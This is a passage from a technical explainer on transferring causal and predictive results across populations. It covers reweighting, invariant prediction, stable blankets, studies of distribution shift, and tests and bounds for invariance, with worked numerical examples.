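A less obvious mistake is to reweight by the wrong variable. Suppose the trial recorded job titles instead of experience, and all novices at the first company were "junior" and all experts "senior". At the second company, 40% of staff are junior and 60% senior, so the formula gives $0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 5 = 11$ points. That is correct if titles mean the same at both companies. But perhaps the second company also has 80% novices and calls half of them senior. The true effect is then 17 points, and the adjustment has made the estimate worse. The recorded titles are identical in both cases, so they can't show whether the adjustment is correct. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills as a stand-in for age, and conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

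The weights also change if $z$ is a result of the treatment. Suppose the tool works through how often people use it. In the trial, half the staff with the tool used it daily and solved 80% of problems, while the other half solved 60%, for an average of 70%. At another company, only 20% of those who have the tool use it daily, so the predicted average is $0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 60\% = 64\%$. The right weights are $P^*(z \mid x)$, the frequency of use among people at the new company who have the tool. This calculation assumes that daily users don't differ from the rest in other ways that affect their work, and that the people who already have the tool are typical in how much they use it.

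One objection to these methods is that they are not new. *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review of Pearl's popular book on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that such problems never looked hopeless to statisticians who knew poststratification (reweighting by group), multilevel models and regressions with interactions. The arithmetic is indeed old, and Pearl and Bareinboim themselves trace it to a century-old practice in demography. The graph adds a way to decide whether to do the arithmetic. In the job titles example, any standard program would give 11 points, but judging whether to believe that result requires knowing how the second company assigns titles.

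That knowledge has to come from outside the data, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that it is more demanding than the knowledge needed to draw a graph for a single population. They argue that researchers who transfer results rely on such assumptions anyway, but prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

### Why direct causes are safest in the worst case

Many AI systems only predict, and for them the question is which inputs to use. An example from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, shows the trade-off. An illness $Y$ has two direct causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

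$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4,$$

where each $U$ is independent noise with variance 1. A developer trains a model in one population and uses it in another, where something adds $t$ to $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$. For skin cancer, for instance, a difference in skin tone could change how one symptom looks. The mechanisms behind $Y$ and $X_4$ stay the same.

A model that uses only the two causes has an average squared error of 1, the variance of $U_Y$. Each symptom gives a noisy reading of $U_Y$, and the best estimate of $U_Y$ is the sum of the two readings divided by three. Using both symptoms this way reduces the error to 1/3 in the original population. In the new population, the reading from $X_3$ shifts by $t$, so the estimate shifts by $t/3$ and the error rises to $1/3 + t^2/9$.

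| Size of the change, $t$ | Direct causes only | Causes and $X_4$ | All four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.11 |

The model with all four inputs is the best of the three until $t$ reaches about 1.2, and it beats the direct-causes model until $t$ reaches about 2.4.

To see why theorists still recommend direct causes, consider a model that uses the causes and gives the reading from $X_3$ a weight $w$. Its error is

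$$(1-w)^2 + w^2 + w^2t^2.$$

Unless $w = 0$, a large enough $t$ makes this error arbitrarily large. If the symptoms could change in any way, the only safe choice is to ignore them and predict from the direct causes. This result allows arbitrary changes to every input but requires the mechanism that produces the outcome to stay the same. It therefore rules out arbitrarily large errors from changed inputs, but a model that uses only the direct causes can still predict poorly under ordinary conditions.

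If the developer knows that $t$ will not exceed 1, the best weight is 1/3, and the worst possible error is 0.67 instead of 1. Anchor regression makes this kind of compromise between using only causes and using all available predictors.

### Learning what is invariant

A photograph or a free-text record has no columns from which to pick the direct causes. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn a suitable summary of the input instead. The model converts the input into a representation $\phi(X)$ and applies a predictor $f$ to it. With $R^e$ for the expected loss in training environment $e$, IRM solves

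$$\min_{\phi,\,f} \sum_e R^e(f \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f \in \arg\min_{f'} R^e(f' \circ \phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires the same $f$ to be the best predictor from $\phi(X)$ in every training environment. If a symptom is related to the illness differently in two hospitals, a representation that includes the symptom unchanged will usually have a different best predictor in each, so training should remove the symptom from the representation.

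IRM can learn only from differences that occur in the training data. Suppose two training populations in Kostin and colleagues' example differ only in the cause $X_1$. The relation between the illness and the four inputs is then identical in both, so IRM keeps all four. If $X_3$ later changes by 5, the error is 3.11. Kostin and colleagues show that two related methods end up with the same model. (Invariant causal prediction, which uses statistical tests, would identify only $X_1$ as a cause, and a model based on it alone also fails when $X_2$ changes.)

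Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why invariant predictors often do worse than ordinarily trained models on realistic benchmarks. Researchers usually can't tell from the available environments which inputs are invariant, and even the correct invariant inputs may predict poorly in the environment where someone wants to use them.

A few labelled cases from the new population can help with both problems. The developer trains several candidate models on the old data, each with different inputs, and uses the new cases to choose between them. If two candidates' errors in the new population differ by $\Delta$, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, plus a minimum that grows with the number of inputs. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can reliably improve on this dependence on $\Delta$. Choosing is therefore easy after a large change, because the bad candidates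 make such large errors that a few cases are enough to rule them out. In simulations of the illness example, four labelled cases were enough for small and large values of $t$ but often led to a poor choice in between, where eight did much better.

### Stable blankets and car insurance

In the illness example, predicting from the causes together with $X_4$ gave an error of 0.5 for every value of $t$, half the error of predicting from the causes alone. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies when such a set of inputs is the right choice for someone who expects people to react to the model.

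In one example, an insurer predicts whether a customer will make a claim from the car's colour and its number of safety features. Both are correlated with claims, but only safety features affect them. Customers can find out what lowers the premium by requesting quotes on a website. Installing safety features lowers both the premium and the risk, while choosing a different colour lowers only the premium. If the insurer uses only direct causes of claims to make its predictions, customers gain nothing by choosing a different colour.

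Using only direct causes can waste information that nobody is able to manipulate. The stable blanket adds some of it back. Let $C$ be the direct effects of the outcome that people can't manipulate, leaving out any that depend on a direct effect they can. Then

$$\text{stable blanket} = \text{direct causes of } Y \,\cup\, C \,\cup\, \text{other direct causes of } C.$$

The original insurance example contains no effects of the outcome, so suppose the insurer wants to know whether an applicant had an accident last year. Annual mileage is a direct cause. A police record is an effect that the applicant can't change, so it belongs to $C$. The blanket also includes how thoroughly the local police record accidents, because this is another cause of the record and affects how likely an accident is when there is no record. If 10% of applicants had an accident and the police record 80% of accidents,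 the probability that an applicant without a record had an accident is about 2%. If the police record only 20%, it is about 8%. The applicant's description of the car is an effect they can manipulate, so the blanket excludes it, along with any repair estimate based on it.

Kühne and colleagues prove that among all predictors that avoid the excluded effects, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest expected loss in every environment that people's permitted changes can produce. In any given environment, it therefore does at least as well as the predictor based on direct causes. However, people may react differently to the two predictors and so produce different environments. Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket still does at least as well if people try to make the predictions as wrong as possible, or if they want a more favorable prediction and weigh it against the effort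 or expense of changing their data, as in the strategic classification models. If people have other aims, the predictor based on direct causes can do better.

Kühne and colleagues prove the stronger claim that no predictor of any kind has a lower worst-case loss, assuming that people can manipulate their data strongly enough to make the excluded variables useless. Their counterexample, adapted here to insurance, shows that the claim can fail without this assumption. Suppose half of all applicants had an accident, and each applicant chooses one of two garages for an inspection. One garage is always right and the other is wrong 10% of the time. The stable blanket excludes the choice of garage because applicants control it and may base it on whether they had an accident. It also excludes the inspection report, which depends on the garage. With no variables left, the insurer predicts 50% for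 everyone and has an average squared error of 0.25. An insurer who used the garage and its report would have an error of at most 0.09 whatever the applicants did, because even the worse garage is right 90% of the time.

Kühne and colleagues also tested the method on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and several sensors. A program tried to lower a model's predictions by choosing from up to 49 settings that altered one pair of sensors. The program strongly influenced only the model that used all the variables, and that model had the highest error when many settings were available.

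The developers of the device had published a partial causal graph. If that graph were complete, the stable blanket would contain only the colour settings, but statistical tests contradicted the assumption that it was complete. Kühne and colleagues suspect that something hidden, such as background light, influences all the sensors. A method that compared training environments without using the graph selected a larger set of variables and had a lower error. If the graph is this easy to get wrong for a laboratory device, a graph for car insurance or welfare claims deserves less trust.

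### Sixteen tasks on real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested how useful causal predictors are in practice on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task is to predict a category, such as whether someone has diabetes, is unemployed or votes. The data are divided into domains, such as groups of people or places, so researchers can train a model in some domains and test it in others.

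For each task, Nastl and Hardt sorted the variables using published research and, for some medical data, a practitioner's advice. They called a variable causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Their longer list of "arguably causal" variables also included those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. In the diabetes task, they classified education and former smoking as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as an effect of the disease.

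| Task | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The main results come from about 42,000 models, trained with methods from decision trees to neural networks. The best model of each kind was chosen by its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. Another 468,000 models were trained to check the conclusions.

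In all 16 tasks, the models with all variables had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domains, allowing for statistical error. Models using the longer list of causal variables were also more accurate than those using the shorter list in every task. In seven tasks, causal models lost significantly more accuracy in a new domain than the models with all variables did. They lost less only in predicting hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Models with few causal variables did this in seven of the 16 tasks. Nastl and Hardt identified variables that were effects of the outcome in five tasks, and adding them to the causal variables improved accuracy in new domains every time.

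IRM and similar methods need several training domains, which eight of the tasks provide. These methods did not improve on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal variables in any of those eight tasks. Algorithms for discovering causes from data usually found none.

The conclusions hardly depend on how Nastl and Hardt classified any single variable. They also tried 500 random subsets of the variables for each task, and almost none significantly outperformed the full set. The exception is ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. Models did better in new domains without the variable for the skill being tested, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result, but it doesn't favour causal predictors, because the skill is clearly a cause of the answer.

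### What the study does and does not refute

Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. One assumption that probably fails is that the model includes every direct cause. The model of hospital mortality has five causal variables out of 7,491, so it almost certainly lacks many of them. The study therefore tests what happens when careful researchers do their best with real records, not what would happen if they knew every cause. That makes it more useful to someone choosing inputs in practice.

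The mechanism may also differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists would expect this, since smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. They also describe a form of covariate shift in which a model should use all the available variables. If the domains differ only in how common each kind of person is, and the variables describe people well enough, the best predictor in one domain is the best in all of them, so leaving variables out can only make predictions worse.

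A single accuracy figure for new domains also doesn't measure performance in the worst one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) presents a causally motivated method that was only competitive with others on average across domains but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain. The illness example would lead one to expect this result, but the method's developers tested it themselves, on datasets they chose.

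### The reply that blames hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues accept Nastl and Hardt's findings and attribute them to hidden confounders that differ between domains. They argue that these differences change the relation between the measured causes and the outcome, even if the full mechanism stays the same. A variable that is not a cause can then improve predictions by acting as a proxy for a hidden confounder.

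Suppose the university that has no record of school quality adds the applicant's postal district, which doesn't affect results but indicates school quality exactly. The slope on test scores is now 1 in both regions, so the model remains valid in the new region. A rule of using only direct causes as predictors would have excluded the district. Adding it works only if districts and school quality are related in the same way in both regions, so it can fail for the same reason as the job titles.

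Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment as well as those that all environments share. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, also attribute the shift to a hidden confounder. Their solution, as Reddy and colleagues describe it, is a set of specialised models, one for each value of the confounder. It assumes that every value in the new environment also occurred in training. This is the same requirement about the range of the data, applied to a variable that nobody has measured.

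To support their explanation, Reddy and colleagues trained five kinds of model on datasets from the same collection. The table gives their average accuracy in new domains, in percent. XGBoost is based on decision trees, and the last three methods are designed to be robust across environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
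| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For XGBoost, the most accurate method, adding the arguably causal variables to the causal ones gains 6.8 points, and adding all the remaining variables gains only 0.3 more. For three of the other methods, the arguably causal list does slightly better than the full one. In these data, then, causal models do worse mostly because their list of variables is too short, and there is little evidence that clearly non-causal variables add much. The figures are averages over random settings of each method, so careful tuning might change how the methods compare, including IRM's poor results.

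The direct evidence for hidden confounders is weaker. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much inputs and outcomes vary across environments, and found covariate, label and conditional shift in all eight datasets. Hidden confounders would produce this pattern, but so would differences in food stamp rules between states, which change the causal mechanism itself.

Some of the estimates also can't be right. They are measured as mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The inputs and outcome together must give the same total information about the environment whichever is counted first. For food stamps, the published estimates add up to $0.108 + 2.118 = 2.23$ in one order and $0.030 + 0.126 = 0.16$ in the other. The estimate of 2.118, for conditional shift, also exceeds the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no outcome. The argument about stand-ins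 for missing causes does not depend on these numbers, but hidden confounders remain only a plausible hypothesis for explaining the 16 results.

### Natural differences and deliberate manipulation

Nastl and Hardt's study and the theorems about stable blankets concern different kinds of change. The domains in the study differ because people from different backgrounds or places lead different lives. Those differences existed before anyone trained a model, and the study doesn't describe anyone changing a variable to get a more favorable prediction. Kühne and colleagues assume that people see the model and then change the variables that improve their predicted outcome. A variable can therefore be equally informative in fifty states and still become useless for prediction once people learn that the model uses it.

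In the illness example, $t$ would often be small for ordinary differences between places, and using all the inputs is best when $t$ is small. Manipulation can make $t$ large for the inputs that people control. A study of natural differences therefore provides little evidence about manipulation, and the light tunnel provides little evidence about hospitals in another state. Nastl and Hardt name two tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods could help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system. In both, an institution or its practice changes, not just the mix of people.

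Kühne and colleagues describe a case of manipulation in American credit scoring. People can be authorised users of someone else's credit card, and scoring models traditionally treated such accounts as if they belonged to the authorised user. Companies began adding applicants, in name only, to strangers' well-kept accounts, typically for $1,000 to $2,000. This improved applicants' records without changing how reliably they repaid debts. Kenneth Brevoort and colleagues estimated that one such account would move 28% of "subprime" and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a higher category.

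In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts. Brevoort and colleagues found that leaving these accounts out made no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy, but made predictions significantly worse for people with two or fewer accounts of their own. Ignoring the accounts also posed a legal problem, because American rules require lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, and credit records don't show which authorised users are married to the account holder. FICO instead kept the accounts in the model and reduced their weight.

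## How to test for invariance and bound the change that cannot be seen

An analyst can use a causal argument to work out which relationships should survive a change in surroundings, then use statistical tests to check which ones survived earlier changes. Every test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the analyst rejects if the data fit it badly enough. In tests of invariance, this claim is usually that nothing has changed, so a system passes when the analyst fails to find a change. Until outcomes exist in the new setting, no test can detect a change in how they depend on the inputs, so the analyst has to assume a limit on that change.

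### Holding out a site or a later period

The simplest test needs only data that the developer already has. Instead of splitting the cases at random, the developer keeps back one whole site or the most recent year, trains the model on the rest, and compares its accuracy on the two parts. A random split would put cases from every site in both parts, so it couldn't reveal differences between sites. With $P$ for the environments used in training and $Q$ for the one held out, the null hypothesis is

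$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f).$$

Suppose the benefits office's system answers 84% of 1,000 test questions correctly in its own district and 81% of 400 questions in a neighbouring one. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 percentage points. If the system were equally accurate in both districts, a gap of 3 points or more would still arise by chance about 19% of the time, so the office can't conclude that its accuracy differs between them.

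*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) collects 15 prediction tasks that test models on schools, regions or groups of people left out of training. Models based on decision trees lost between 1 percentage point of accuracy, when predicting income in another region, and 34 points, when predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer a question correctly. These figures don't show how common such losses are, because Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks with a statistically significant difference in performance.

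Across the tasks and 19 kinds of model, accuracy inside the training domains and the change in the outcome's frequency together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy outside those domains. A developer might be able to use this relationship to predict accuracy in a new place, if they know how common the outcome is there. Official statistics sometimes supply that figure, for instance for unemployment. Otherwise the developer has to collect outcomes, and could then measure the accuracy directly.

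A test on data from a later year covers only the changes that happened in that year. A model trained on records up to 2018 and tested on those from 2019 could have passed easily and then failed in 2020. The held-out data also lose their value as a test if the developer tries many models and keeps the one that does best on them.

### Comparing the inputs

An analyst with inputs but no outcomes from the new setting can test whether the inputs have changed. The null hypothesis is $Q(X) = P(X)$. For a single input such as age, a standard two-sample test is enough. With hundreds of inputs, a common approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can do no better than guess. Suppose the office gives such a classifier 200 claims that were not in its training data, half from each year, and it assigns 118 of them to the right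 year. Guessing would get at least 118 right less than 1% of the time, so the office can reject the null hypothesis.

The change may still be harmless. If the office has redesigned its claim form, a classifier could recognise every new claim even though the system still answers claimants' questions as well as before. Passing the test can be more misleading. In the first section, new rules for group A lowered the system's accuracy from 84% to 72%, but a comparison of inputs would have found nothing because the claimants and their questions stayed the same.

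### Splitting a fall in accuracy

A few hundred cases with known outcomes may be too few to train a new model but enough to find out why the old one does worse. Suppose both changes from the first section happen at once at the benefits office. Group A's share of cases falls from 80% to 30%, and new rules lower the model's accuracy for group A from 90% to 75%, while its accuracy for group B stays at 60%. Overall accuracy falls by 19.5 points, from 84% to 64.5%.

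Write $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ for the expected loss on input $x$ before and after the change. The standard split, as *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents it, is

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_P(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P(X)]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q(X) - r_P(X)]}_{\text{conditional shift}}.$$

This decomposition attributes 15 points to the new mix and 4.5 to the new rules. But it requires the old loss $r_P(x)$ for every input in the new setting, including inputs that never occurred in the old one. If the new district had claimants from a group C that was absent from the old district, the old results would not show how well the system would have answered them under the old rules.

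Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the old and new losses only on inputs that are reasonably common in both settings. They define a shared distribution $S$, whose density is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the inputs in the old and new settings. The change in loss then has three parts:

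$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{more hard cases of a familiar kind}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{conditional shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{rare or unseen cases}}.$$

To estimate them, the analyst trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as in the previous test. With equal numbers of old and new cases, each old case gets a weight proportional to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case a weight proportional to the probability that it is old. Cases that the classifier identifies correctly and with confidence therefore get almost no weight. The weighted averages of the losses estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]$, and the only remaining step is subtraction.

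At the benefits office, the shared distribution has 58% group A, so it gives yet another answer about how much the new rules matter:

| Mix used to compare old and new accuracy | Share of group A | Points lost to the new rules | Points lost to the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new mix | 30% | 4.5 | 15.0 |
| The shared distribution | 58% | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| The old mix | 80% | 12.0 | 7.5 |

All three rows are correct. Each member of group A loses 15 points under the new rules, and the rows differ in how many of those members they count. An analyst who reports such a split should therefore state the mix of groups.

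The split is useful because different causes call for different remedies. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues used census data to predict whether people have a job. A model trained in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to conditional shift. The researchers had left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. When they added education and retrained the model, still using only people from West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. They knew which variable was missing because they built the example, but in practice someone has to guess.

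In two other experiments, the training data had too many people aged 25 or under. In one, the data contained nobody older, and the loss of accuracy came mainly from rare or unseen cases. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. In the other, the data contained some older people, and more of the loss came from familiar kinds of cases that had become more common. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

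Cai and colleagues also used their method to find out why a popular remedy for distribution shift had failed on satellite images. The remedy trains a neural network to represent old and new images in a way that makes them hard to tell apart, which in effect trains it to pass the comparison of inputs. Compared with an ordinary network, it lost less accuracy to changes in how common each representation was, but more to changes in which land uses went with the same representation. Overall, it did no better.

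The null hypothesis for the middle term is that the conditional shift leaves the average loss on the shared cases unchanged, $\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P] = 0$. This can be true even if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, for example if accuracy fell by 10 points for half of the shared cases and rose by 10 for the other half. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* proposes a method for finding such cases. It first checks whether the covariate shift or the conditional shift has left any subgroup with a large loss, and if so, it looks for the variables responsible. A rule change can also go undetected when the system gave a wrong answer under the old rule and gives a different wrong answer under the new one, because its accuracy stays the same.

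### Invariant causal prediction

These tests check whether one model or one set of inputs has changed. With data from several environments, an analyst can also search for relationships that have stayed the same, whereas a test of super exogeneity examines one relationship that the analyst has already chosen. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced a method for this search, invariant causal prediction, in 2016. The method tests, for each subset $S$ of the inputs, the null hypothesis $H_{0,S}$ that the relation between those inputs and the outcome $Y$ is invariant across the observed environments.

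The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 5%.
2. Test $H_{0,S}$ at level $\alpha$ for every subset $S$, including the empty one.
3. Keep the subsets that the tests do not reject.
4. Report only the inputs that belong to all of the remaining subsets.

If $S^*$ is the set of direct causes of $Y$ and $\hat S$ is the reported set, then

$$\Pr(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

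$S^*$ satisfies its null hypothesis, so the test rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever the test keeps $S^*$, every reported input belongs to $S^*$, because the algorithm reports only inputs found in every subset the test keeps. Mistakes about other subsets can't invalidate the guarantee, so the analyst doesn't have to correct for the number of tests.

Suppose a university knows the exam results and study hours of students from two regions, and whether each student later won a prize. Studying improves results, and students with good results win prizes. Students in one region study more, and schools there give prizes more freely.

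| Inputs in the subset | Test with plenty of data | Test with little data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rejects | Rejects |
| Hours of study | Does not reject | Does not reject |
| Prize | Rejects | Does not reject |
| Both | Rejects | Does not reject |
| Reported causes | Hours of study | None |

With little data, the tests miss the difference in how schools give prizes. The subset containing only hours of study and the subset containing only the prize then both pass. They have no input in common, so the algorithm returns an empty set. A weak test therefore makes the answer less informative, but not wrong. An empty answer always satisfies the guarantee, so it is not evidence that no input is a cause.

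A subset that passes may contain inputs that are not causes. In the illness example from the previous section, where the two populations differed only in the cause $X_1$, every subset that includes $X_1$ passes, even if it also contains symptoms.

The guarantee also requires that the mechanism behind the outcome is the same in every environment and that no hidden confounder distorts it. If one region has stricter examiners, even the true causes fail the test. The algorithm may then reject every subset, in which case the analyst at least has a warning. But another subset may pass by accident and put a false cause in the answer. Testing every subset can also be impractical, since 20 inputs have more than a million subsets.

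### When the same score means different things

All these tests assume that the outcome measures the same thing in every environment. That may not be true of a questionnaire or an exam, where people in two groups can have the same ability or opinion and still get different scores. In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a questionnaire or exam has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the underlying trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to.

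Suppose users in two countries rate a chatbot from 1 to 7 on three questions: whether its answers were clear, whether they were useful, and whether the user would recommend it. A common model of the answer to question $j$ in country $g$ is

$$x_{jg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta + \varepsilon_{jg},$$

where $\eta$ is the user's satisfaction, $\lambda_{jg}$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\tau_{jg}$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_{jg}$ is noise. The null hypothesis is that each question has the same $\lambda$ and the same $\tau$ in both countries. Researchers usually test the $\lambda$s first. If only those are equal, they can compare how satisfaction relates to other things, such as age, but not its average level in the two countries.

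Suppose users are equally satisfied in both countries, but those in the second dislike recommending products, so they answer the third question one point lower. Their average over the three questions is a third of a point lower, and a developer might conclude that the chatbot works worse there. With enough respondents, the test would reject the null hypothesis, because only one question differs. The developer could then leave that question out.

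Now suppose that people in the second country are more reserved and answer all three questions one point lower. If satisfaction affects all three answers equally, the data look the same as if these users were less satisfied, and the test passes. Passing therefore can't rule out a bias that all the questions share, and the developer needs other evidence to find one, such as how often users return. Translated benchmarks have the same problem. An analyst can find one badly translated question among fifty, but if the translation makes every question slightly harder, the model just appears weaker.

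### Why failing to find a change is weak evidence

The benefits office found no significant difference between 84% and 81% accuracy. But with the numbers of questions it used, a test at the 5% level would detect a real 3-point fall in the neighbouring district only about 26% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the office would need about 2,500 questions from each district. The 95% confidence interval, which runs from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 7.5, is more informative than the test result.

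An office that wants evidence of stability can run an equivalence test, which reverses the usual null hypothesis. It first chooses a tolerance, such as the 5 points from the first section, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that accuracy fell by at least that much. At the 5% level, it can do so if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the drop is below 5 points. Here the upper end is about 6.7, so the office can't conclude that accuracy stayed within the tolerance. It hasn't shown that accuracy changed, either. The test also helps with very large samples, where an ordinary test rejects the hypothesis of no change even if the change is too small to matter.

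Tests become weaker still when the analyst compares a whole relationship across many inputs. *Testing Generalizability in Causal Inference* (de Vassimon Manela, Yang and Evans, 2024) addresses this problem for models that estimate how a treatment affects different kinds of people. Testing the estimate for every kind of person would have very little power, so the paper tests only the average effect. The analyst first models how outcomes depend on treatment and covariates in domain B, which also fixes the true average effect there. The analyst then uses that relation to simulate outcomes for people in domain A, trains the model under test on the simulated data, and uses it to predict the average effect in B. The null hypothesis is that this prediction equals the true average effect.

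This gives developers a clearer criterion than a raw error. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues point out that an average squared error of 5 in a new domain doesn't by itself show whether a model generalises. But the p-value has a similar weakness, because the analyst decides how many datasets to simulate, and with enough of them the test will reject a model for a trivial error. The simulation also uses the same relation between covariates and outcomes in both domains, so passing shows that a model can cope with a different mix of people but provides no evidence that the relation really is the same in both places.

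### Three assumptions about outcomes nobody has observed

People often have to decide before any outcomes are available. For example, a company considering an AI tool might have only another company's trial and a list of its own staff. The trial's usual confidence interval is too narrow for this decision. Gupta and Rothenhäusler note in *The s-value* that p-values and confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from not observing the full population, while distributions also change between places and over time. They propose a separate measure of how unstable an estimate is under such changes.

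To see what is missing, let $\varphi$ be a number computed for each participant so that its average is the treatment effect. If a fair coin decides who gets the tool, $\varphi$ is $2Y$ for people with the tool and $-2Y$ for people without it. Let $\varphi_P(X)$ be the average of $\varphi$ for people with characteristics $X$ in the original trial. The difference between the effects in the two places is

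$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi_P(X)] - \mathbb{E}_P[\varphi_P(X)]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi - \varphi_P(X)]}_{\text{conditional shift}}.$$

The company can estimate the first part by reweighting the trial to match its own staff, but the second part depends on outcomes it doesn't have.

The most common assumption is that the conditional shift is zero. If so, the reweighted estimate is right apart from sampling error, and the interval is narrow.

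An analyst can instead set a limit on how far the conditional distribution may move and find the largest and smallest effects within that limit. Ai and Ren (2024) use this approach for the predictions of machine learning models. They first reweight for the visible covariate shift and then guard against the worst conditional shift within a set distance. Separating the two shifts avoids treating a measurable change as unknown. But the analyst still has to choose the distance, which can't be determined from the original setting's data.

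Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, propose a third assumption, that the visible shift limits the invisible one. If two groups of people differ little in age, education and income, they probably also differ little in ways that nobody recorded. The conditional shift and the covariate shift are in different units, so the researchers standardise both. They divide the conditional shift by the spread of $\varphi$ that the covariates leave unexplained:

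$$t_{Y\mid X} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi - \varphi_P(X)]}{\mathrm{sd}_P(\varphi - \varphi_P(X))}.$$

For the covariate shift, let $d_1, \dots, d_L$ be the differences between the two groups' averages on $L$ uncorrelated covariates, each in standard deviations of the original group. The measure is roughly the typical size of these differences:

$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + \dots + d_L^2}{L}}.$$ If $|t_{Y\mid X}| \le t_X$, the effect in the new place lies within $t_X \times \mathrm{sd}_P(\varphi - \varphi_P(X))$ of the reweighted estimate.

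An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In a trial, an AI tool saves 5 minutes per task, or 4.9 after reweighting for the second company's staff. The unexplained spread of $\varphi$ is 20 minutes, the two workforces differ by $t_X = 0.07$, and each company contributes 10,000 tasks. For the worst case, the analyst allows a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) of up to 0.02. If the data are normally distributed, the average can then move by up to $20\sqrt{2 \times 0.02} = 4$ minutes.

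| Assumption about the conditional shift | Predicted saving in a trial at the second company |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 to 5.4 minutes |
| Limited by the visible covariate shift | 2.8 to 6.9 minutes |
| Worst case within the chosen distance | 0.9 to 8.9 minutes, before sampling error |

In the middle row, the conditional shift can be up to about 1.5 times the covariate shift. Jin and colleagues found that the ratio of the two measures was roughly normally distributed, and they suggest 0.75 times the usual normal multiplier as a reasonable choice, which gives $0.75 \times 1.96 \approx 1.5$ for a 95% interval. If the ratio followed that distribution exactly, the simpler rule that the conditional shift is no larger than the covariate shift would hold about 82% of the time.

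### Evidence from 680 replications

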